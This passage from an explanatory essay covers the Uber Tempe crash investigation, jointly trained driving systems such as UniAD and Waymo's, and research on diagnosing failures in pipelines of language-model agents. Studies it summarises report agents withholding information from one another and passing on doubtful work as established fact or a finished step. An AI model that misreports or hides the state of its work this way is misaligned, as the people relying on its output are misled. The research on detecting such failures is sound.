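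Volvo's braking system was a finished module with its own sensors and software, but Uber could not run it alongside its own system without changing other parts. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command should take priority.

### Tracing the fault and repairing it

The investigation is strong evidence for Drexler's claim that people can analyse a system made of parts. The software recorded each stage's output in readable form, so investigators could trace the error from the changing labels to the lost history, the wrong paths and the late response, and then identify the design rules responsible. They needed Uber's cooperation, because the company provided the data and a playback of what the sensors had recorded.

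NTSB's explanation of the classifier is less complete. In one passage, it says the software never labelled the woman a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. Elsewhere, it says the software could identify pedestrians outside crosswalks but did not assign them the goal of crossing. If the first explanation is right, an assumption about where people walk affected the labels as well as the predictions.

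Before Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, allow for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, and stop delaying emergency braking. Uber ran a September 2018 version on the sensor data from the crash. That version labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it, early enough to avoid her.

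The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, notes that this version also contained other changes. The simulation therefore shows that the repairs worked in combination, but not which were necessary. Giving pedestrians a new goal would have done nothing on its own, because the old classifier never labelled the woman a pedestrian. A classifier that labelled her correctly and consistently might have been enough, since the old software could already predict a crossing from a pedestrian's movement.

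Removing the delay safely also depends on the earlier stages, because a car that reacts at once to every false alarm may brake hard for no reason. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph in Tempe, so this is weak evidence about faster roads.

### The safety driver and the company

The safety driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Video from inside the car shows that for 34% of the time the car was moving, she was looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

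Uber had banned phones and had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew from two people to one so it could run more cars, reasoning that a new tablet made the second person's note-taking simple enough for the driver to do. Uber's self-driving group had no safety division and no manager responsible only for safety. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of drivers as contributing causes and traced them to an inadequate safety culture. The NTSB also cited the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

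The driver's inattention was partly a predictable result of the automation. Research cited in the report found that people are bad at monitoring automated systems, and that they are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. Making the software more reliable may therefore make the driver less likely to catch its remaining mistakes. Similarly, improving one model in a chain can make the whole system worse.

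Several of Uber's decisions made the car depend more on its driver. The software delayed braking for a second, partly to give her time to take over, and with Volvo's system off, no other software could brake if Uber's didn't. But Uber had removed the second person from the car and seldom checked on the driver, so nothing made up for her inattention.

### Training the stages together

Researchers have since moved towards driving systems whose stages train together, for reasons that partly apply to the Tempe crash. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, argued that separately trained models lose information when they pass on results, and that their errors accumulate. They also considered the opposite design, a single network that goes straight from camera images to a planned path, inadequate for guaranteeing safety and for letting people understand its decisions,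 especially in busy cities.

Their system, UniAD, keeps recognizable stages that track nearby road users, map the road, forecast how others will move, forecast which places they will occupy, and plan the car's path. The tracking, mapping and forecasting stages pass on lists of numbers called queries, which can hold more information than a label and a box around an object. The tracker keeps updating the query for each road user until that road user disappears from view. When a label changed in Tempe, Uber's system lost what it had learned about the pedestrian's movement, which would not have to happen in UniAD.

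The stages also adapt to one another's faults. The forecasting stage starts from the tracker's estimate of an object's position, which may be wrong, so during training Hu and colleagues adjusted the correct path to one that a real object could follow from the wrong starting point. This is a sensible way to handle errors, but it probably makes the tracker harder to replace, because the forecaster was trained on the old tracker's errors.

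Hu and colleagues reported that UniAD substantially outperformed earlier systems in every respect on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, and used ablations to test what different parts of the design contributed. Later researchers have mostly accepted the result. *ProDrive* (2026) credits UniAD with showing that joint training greatly reduces the errors that build up in a sequence of modules, and *ALN-P3* (2025) describes significant gains from training all the tasks together. A survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), calls UniAD a conceptual turning point.

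However, *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) notes that UniAD had passed only an open-loop evaluation, which compares a system's planned paths with recorded drives. The plans never move the car, so the test cannot show whether a small mistake puts the car in a position where it makes a larger one. Such errors are the most relevant to a claim about accumulating errors. The evidence for joint training is therefore good on planning accuracy but weaker on safety.

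### Stages that people can still inspect

When Tesla replaced its modular driving system with an end-to-end one, it gave up some of the advantages that helped investigators in Tempe. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, as saying that the company had used a modular approach because it was "so much easier to debug", but switched because "codifying human values was really difficult". This fits Sculley and colleagues' point about behaviour that nobody can write down as rules, and Ngo's doubt that modules specified by people can compete.

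Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, combines the two approaches. According to *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo trains its model end to end, and the model's components exchange learned numbers much as UniAD's stages do. The model also produces structured outputs, such as objects and road features, that people and programs can read. Waymo uses these for simulation, evaluation and safety checks while the car is driving, and a separate validation layer checks the model's proposed paths.

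In August 2026 Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). He has experience to draw on, since Waymo has driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. But Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants for the industry also favour Waymo, which has a head start over rivals such as Tesla and Wayve. Waymo has not published a comparison that separates the effect of the structured outputs from that of its other advantages, such as detailed maps and the combination of cameras, lidar and radar.

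A validation layer protects best when it does not miss the same things as the planner. Volvo's emergency braking had its own radar and camera, so it could have detected the woman however Uber's software classified her. Waymo says its safety checks use the structured outputs, which come from the same model that plans the path. If that model misses a pedestrian, the checks might miss them too, unless they also use other data.

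Readable outputs may also reveal less about a jointly trained system than they did about Uber's. *PARA-Drive* (2024) found that a planner could match the best results while receiving only the shared internal picture of the road, with tasks such as detection and prediction used as additional training. In such a system, a list of detected objects shows what the network can recognize but not necessarily what the planner used, so the list could include a pedestrian who had no effect on the plan.

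Engineers can test for this by editing the readable output and checking whether the plan changes, as Nushi and colleagues did when they corrected the captioner's word lists by hand. If they add a pedestrian to the list and the planned path stays the same, the planner is not using the list. They would then have to look for the cause of a bad plan in the network's internal numbers, which are much harder to interpret than the labels in Uber's records.

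## Pipelines of language-model agents: finding and fixing the part at fault

Federal investigators could trace the cause of the Tempe crash because Uber's software had recorded what each stage passed to the next. Such records are even easier to read in a pipeline of language-model agents, because the agents write to one another in ordinary sentences. An agent is a language model that a developer has set up with a role, a record of the conversation so far and often some tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code.

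Suppose the restaurant builds a pipeline to answer complaints. A reader agent summarizes the customer's e-mail and notes the order number. An investigator agent looks up the order and reports when the courier arrived. A writer agent drafts a reply, and a checker agent approves the draft or sends it back with comments. All four agents may use the same language model, each with a different system prompt.

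Each agent in this pipeline has one job and its own instructions, which an engineer can edit without opening the others, and replacing the writer's model means changing one name in a settings file. The arrangement also fits Drexler's footnote, because people can read the messages even though they can't read the model's weights. These features make the pipeline look very modular, but an instruction such as "summarize the e-mail" doesn't specify what the next agent can rely on, which is a reason to doubt that it is.

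### How agent teams fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied seven open-source multi-agent frameworks. MetaGPT and ChatDev imitate a software company. In HyperAgent, a planner directs agents that search, edit and run code, and in AppWorld, a supervisor directs agents for services such as Gmail and Spotify. AG2, Magentic-One and OpenManus are more general. Six of the seven, running on GPT-4o and Claude 3, completed between 13% and 59% of their tasks. They were tested on different benchmarks, so these figures can't be used to rank them.

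The researchers collected more than 200 traces. A trace is the complete record of one run, and these averaged over 15,000 lines. Annotators read more than 150 of them without a list of failures to look for, wrote down what went wrong, and sorted their notes into 14 types of failure. They then checked whether three people using the list would label the same traces the same way. They measured this with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that would occur by chance:

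κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators each find a certain failure in a fifth of the traces. By chance alone they would agree on 0.2² + 0.8² = 68% of them. In the first round kappa was 0.24, which in this example means agreement on 76% of traces. After the annotators rewrote the definitions together, kappa rose to 0.88, or 96% agreement. That is a good result, but it comes from 15 traces and from annotators who had already argued out their differences. OpenAI's o1 model then labelled traces with the same definitions, and its kappa against the experts was 0.77.

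The shares below come from the paper's April 2025 version.

| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design | 42% | Repeating steps, disobeying the task's requirements, not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 37% | Acting against one's own reasoning, not asking for clarification, withholding information |
| Verification of the result | 21% | Stopping too early, checking incompletely or wrongly |

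Another chart in the same version gives 37%, 31% and 31%, so these shares are rough. Cemri and colleagues conclude that many failures come from how developers organize the agents rather than from the limits of single agents, and they conjecture that better models alone will not remove them. That argument depends on how one sorts the failures. They class the most common type, repeating a step (17% of the total), as a design problem, but a stronger model might stop doing it. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o, so this part of the argument needs testing again.

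Cemri and colleagues also note that teams of language-model agents often do little better than a single agent, or than one model that answers several times while a program keeps the best answer. Ngo's doubt that modular AI can compete applies to these teams too.

A developer may be able to foresee some failures from the way the agents are connected. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes case studies in which agents estimated probabilities. When the agents criticized one another, the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. When they worked in sequence, the later agents settled on a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. The researchers think it is feasible, at the scale of their experiment, to predict the most likely failure from a system's specification alone. If this holds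 beyond a few cases, it is an advantage of building AI from explicit parts, since nobody can make such a prediction from the weights of a single model.

The list of 14 failures also has limits. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that Cemri and colleagues built it from systems whose agents share one workspace and one program that directs them. When each agent keeps private records, failures such as a lost conversation history no longer apply, and new ones appear, such as an agent never discovering what another can do.

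### Naming the agent and the step

An engineer with a list of failures still has to decide which agent to repair, because one run can contain several mistakes, some of them harmless. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) calls the mistake that matters a decisive error. An agent's action at one step of a failed run is a decisive error if the run would succeed once that action was corrected, with everything before it unchanged and the later steps free to adjust. If there are several, the earliest one counts.

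The Who&When data set contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. People designed one of these systems, Magentic-One, by hand, and an algorithm assembled the others. Three experts read the records, named the responsible agent and step, and explained their choices. This took them about 84 hours, or nearly half an hour for each failure. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first answers and settled these by discussion. The definition calls for rerunning the task with one action corrected, but the experts instead judged what would have happened.

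Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to do the same job in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time and stopping at the first mistake, and repeatedly deciding which half of the log contained the mistake. The table averages the results over both kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 20.6% | 11.6% |
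| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The paper's summary credits the best method with 53.5% accuracy at finding the agent at fault and 14.2% at finding the exact step, but these results come from two different methods. Reading the whole log helps a model see how each agent behaved, but the model then does worse than guessing at finding the exact step. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods had close to zero accuracy at finding the step. The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek R1 did not do consistently better.

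The methods were more useful when the researchers pooled many runs. All three correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as responsible for the most failures. A team probably needs this information first, to decide which agent to work on, even though it can't trust the methods on any single run.

Later methods are clearly better. *StepFinder* (June 2026) reports that models built for sequences generally find the faulty step more often than language models that read the log. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (August 2026) reported the best result so far on the runs from algorithm-built teams. Its method named the right agent in 71.2% of cases and beat the previous record of 51.6% for finding the right step. The best 2025 method found the step in about a quarter of the same runs.

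The researchers began with the fact that engineers rarely read raw logs from top to bottom. Monitoring tools organize a run by components, actions and dependencies, and engineers follow the links between them. A better-organized log makes the fault easier to find, which is evidence for Drexler's side, because a system must have parts before anyone can organize its records by part.

The paper's other figure, that 84% of its answers fell within three steps of the right one, is less impressive. These logs have at most ten steps, so someone who always answers "step 5" would be that close whenever the right answer is anywhere from step 2 to step 8. Zhang and colleagues left the short logs out of their own test of near misses for this reason.

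*ASCon* (2026), also from August, correctly identifies the agent at fault 81.6% of the time and the step 63.9% of the time on a collection of coding, mathematics and agent tasks. These figures are not directly comparable with the others because it uses Who&When only as a test outside its own domain. Even in its best result, it names the wrong step more than a third of the time.

Newer data sets avoid relying on human judgement. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a set of 12,326 failures from 15 frameworks, all with known causes. Each is a run that originally succeeded but failed once a single controlled error was inserted. These labels are much more reliable than the older ones, but a single fault in a run that otherwise went well is the easiest case to diagnose. When two agents each behave reasonably but misunderstand each other, there may be no single step to correct.

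The restaurant's pipeline shows why there may be no single part at fault. Suppose a customer writes about order 471 and the reader agent notes 417. The investigator finds that order 417 arrived on time, the writer refuses a refund, and the checker approves the letter. The run would have succeeded if the reader had noted the right number, if the investigator had noticed the wrong name on the order, or if the checker had compared the letter with the original e-mail. Under the rule of the earliest decisive error, the reader is at fault. Yet the sensible repair may be in the investigator, where a line of ordinary code can compare the two names and catch every future misreading of this kind, whatever its source.

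*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the visible symptom may come from an earlier mistake and that a run can have several decisive errors. *DeFA* (2026) reports that some runs in Who&When Pro have more than one acceptable answer. The same difficulty arose when the captioner reported a blender that wasn't there, since any of three components could have stopped the error.

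Mistakes like the one about the order number seem to be common. *EAIR* (2026) describes an AI auditor that read 100 of the 1,642 traces that Cemri and colleagues published and reported a problem in 29. In examples from several frameworks, one agent's error or doubt got lost when it handed over its work, and the next agent treated the matter as an established fact, independent confirmation or a finished step. Automatic checks confirmed that the passages the auditor cited were in the traces, but could not confirm that it had understood them correctly.

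### Repairing one agent

Once a team has found the agent at fault, it can rewrite that agent's instructions, give it a better model or rearrange the pipeline. Cemri and colleagues tried clearer role descriptions and changes to the architecture, and raised ChatDev's success rate by up to 15.6 percentage points. ChatDev had produced correct programs in only a third of their tests, so a gain of that size still leaves more than half of its programs wrong, and the researchers concluded that simple fixes were not enough.

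The best evidence that engineers can improve agents one by one remains the work of Chen, Davis and colleagues on choosing a language model for each module. Their program, LLMSelector, relies on the assumption that the whole does better when one module does better. A simple model shows when this is true. If every step has to succeed and the steps succeed independently, the pipeline's success rate is

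P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃

With success rates of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, the pipeline succeeds 64.8% of the time. Raising the first rate to 0.9 lifts this to 72.9%, and improving a step can never lower it. The gain depends on the other steps. If they each succeed only half the time, the same improvement raises the pipeline's success rate from 20% to 22.5%, a change that a small test would miss. This is probably why a search that evaluated modules by the final score alone got stuck, and why asking a language model to evaluate each module separately helped.

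The gains of 5% to 70% that Chen and colleagues measured suggest that many real pipelines are close enough to this model. The model is more plausible for parts that exchange text than it was for the captioner or the car detectors, because a general language model has not learned to compensate for one particular neighbour's errors and can use a correct order number as well as any other reader could.

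A checker doesn't fit the model, because it doesn't simply succeed or fail. The share of mistakes it catches depends on what kind they are. Suppose the restaurant's writer makes a mistake in 200 of every 1,000 replies and the checker catches 150 of these, so 50 bad replies reach customers. A new writer makes only 100 mistakes, but words them so convincingly that the checker catches just 40. Now 60 bad replies reach customers, so the pipeline has got worse even though the writer makes half as many mistakes. The new writer improves the pipeline only if the checker catches more than half of its mistakes, and testing the writer alone can't show whether that happens.

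Some developers therefore tune the parts together. In DSPy, a widely used framework, a developer writes the pipeline as a program with named modules, and an optimizer tries out instructions and worked examples for them to find a combination that raises the final output's score. GEPA, a later optimizer, has a language model read the records of past runs and rewrite the prompt of one module at a time, but it judges each new prompt by the score of the whole system. Zaharia and colleagues likewise remark that components often need to be optimized together to reach the best quality.

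A joint search can find everything that separate repairs would find, so it will usually give better results even when the parts hardly interact. The popularity of these tools therefore doesn't prove that separate repairs fail. Joint search can also make parts harder to replace separately, because a prompt chosen this way may depend on how the surrounding models behave and work poorly when one of them is replaced. The team then has to run the search again. This costs far less than retraining a neural network and is mostly automatic, as long as the team has a score for the final output. A pipeline that answers arithmetic questions has such a score, but the restaurant would have to collect examples of good replies and decide who judges new ones.

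### The 2015 categories applied to agents

In *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt*, Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (August 2026) apply earlier work on technical debt in AI systems to agents. Their previous literature review found 31 kinds of debt in AI systems and sorted them into seven groups by root cause. They now examine what each kind becomes in a system of agents that plan, use tools and keep memories. Glue code, hidden feedback loops and the erosion of boundaries, which Sculley and colleagues described, reappear as corrupted memory, fragile coordination, cascading failures and unsafe decisions. They also add a new kind of debt for the computing power and energy that badly designed agents waste.

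The list of 31 is based on published research about older systems and is extended to agents by analogy. Tukur and colleagues call their method a theory-informed reinterpretation and leave measuring the new debts to future work. Some of the analogies are good. For example, an agent that saves its own conclusions and later reads them back as facts closely resembles the hospital model that learned from records it had altered. But a team cannot learn from an analogy how often this happens or how much harm it does.

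They also draw too sharp a contrast with the past, writing that earlier research assumed static pipelines with fairly isolated components and predictable behaviour. But Sculley and colleagues wrote their paper because the components they worked with were not isolated, and Google's ad model kept learning while it ran.

A different approach is to define the debt so that a company could measure it. Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu (2026), in *Modeling Agentic Technical Debt and Stochastic Tax*, separate debt, which a team can pay down, from a running cost that they call a stochastic tax. The tax covers testing, monitoring, retries and human review, and some of it remains even in a perfectly kept system, because the same request can take a different course each time. In their model, the debt a workflow adds in one period is

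new debt = α × X × Q × (1 − G) + ζ × V × E

The first term covers the team's own changes. X is the pressure to make changes, Q is the share of them that are quick patches, and G is the strength of the team's testing and version control. The second term covers the supplier's changes. V is how much the supplier's models and interfaces change, and E is how exposed the workflow is to those changes. The constants α and ζ set the scale. If a team never takes a shortcut, Q = 0 and only the second term remains. The team can shrink that term only by making the workflow less dependent on a particular model.

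This formula describes what happened to Tursio, whose prompts relied on the way GPT-4 tended to respond. It is still a proposal. Hydari and colleagues illustrate it with a simulated accounts-payable department and a spreadsheet, but they have no data from a real company to show that debt grows this way.

### Easy to swap, hard to check

Parts of the older systems in this field were hard to replace carelessly. The captioner's language model accepted only a list of scored words, and the driving system's planner accepted only the internal signals of the perception model it had trained with, so a part from another system would fail at once or need an adapter. A general language model accepts any text and nearly always returns some, so an engineer can put a new model into the restaurant's pipeline in a minute and every agent will keep running. Most of the programmers in Kim's study of retired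 models switched models without mentioning any systematic test.

Some bad swaps cause errors that are easy to detect. *MASLab* (2025) ran an agent system called AgentVerse on a fairly small model, Qwen-2.5-14B. In one step, the model has to list a set number of agents in a fixed format. Broken formats caused 22% of the system's errors on one set of questions, 53% on another and 57% on a third. A program can detect a broken format and ask the model again.

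A wrong order number in a perfectly formed sentence gets through, and the only evidence of it is a slightly higher rate of bad replies, which takes a lot of data to detect. In the example with the new writer, the share of good replies fell from 95% to 94%. To tell that drop from chance with reasonable confidence, the restaurant would need about 8,000 judged replies from each version. At a minute per reply, checking this one-minute change would take more than 260 hours of reading.

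Testing the connection between two agents takes the restaurant much less work than testing the whole pipeline. The loss came from the checker, which caught 75% of the old writer's mistakes and 40% of the new one's. About 50 mistakes from each writer are enough to show a gap this wide. The restaurant could produce them as Who&When Pro did, by having each writer draft letters that contain a known error, and then count how many the checker misses. The test covers only the kinds of errors someone thinks to include, and the new writer may make a kind that nobody has seen yet.
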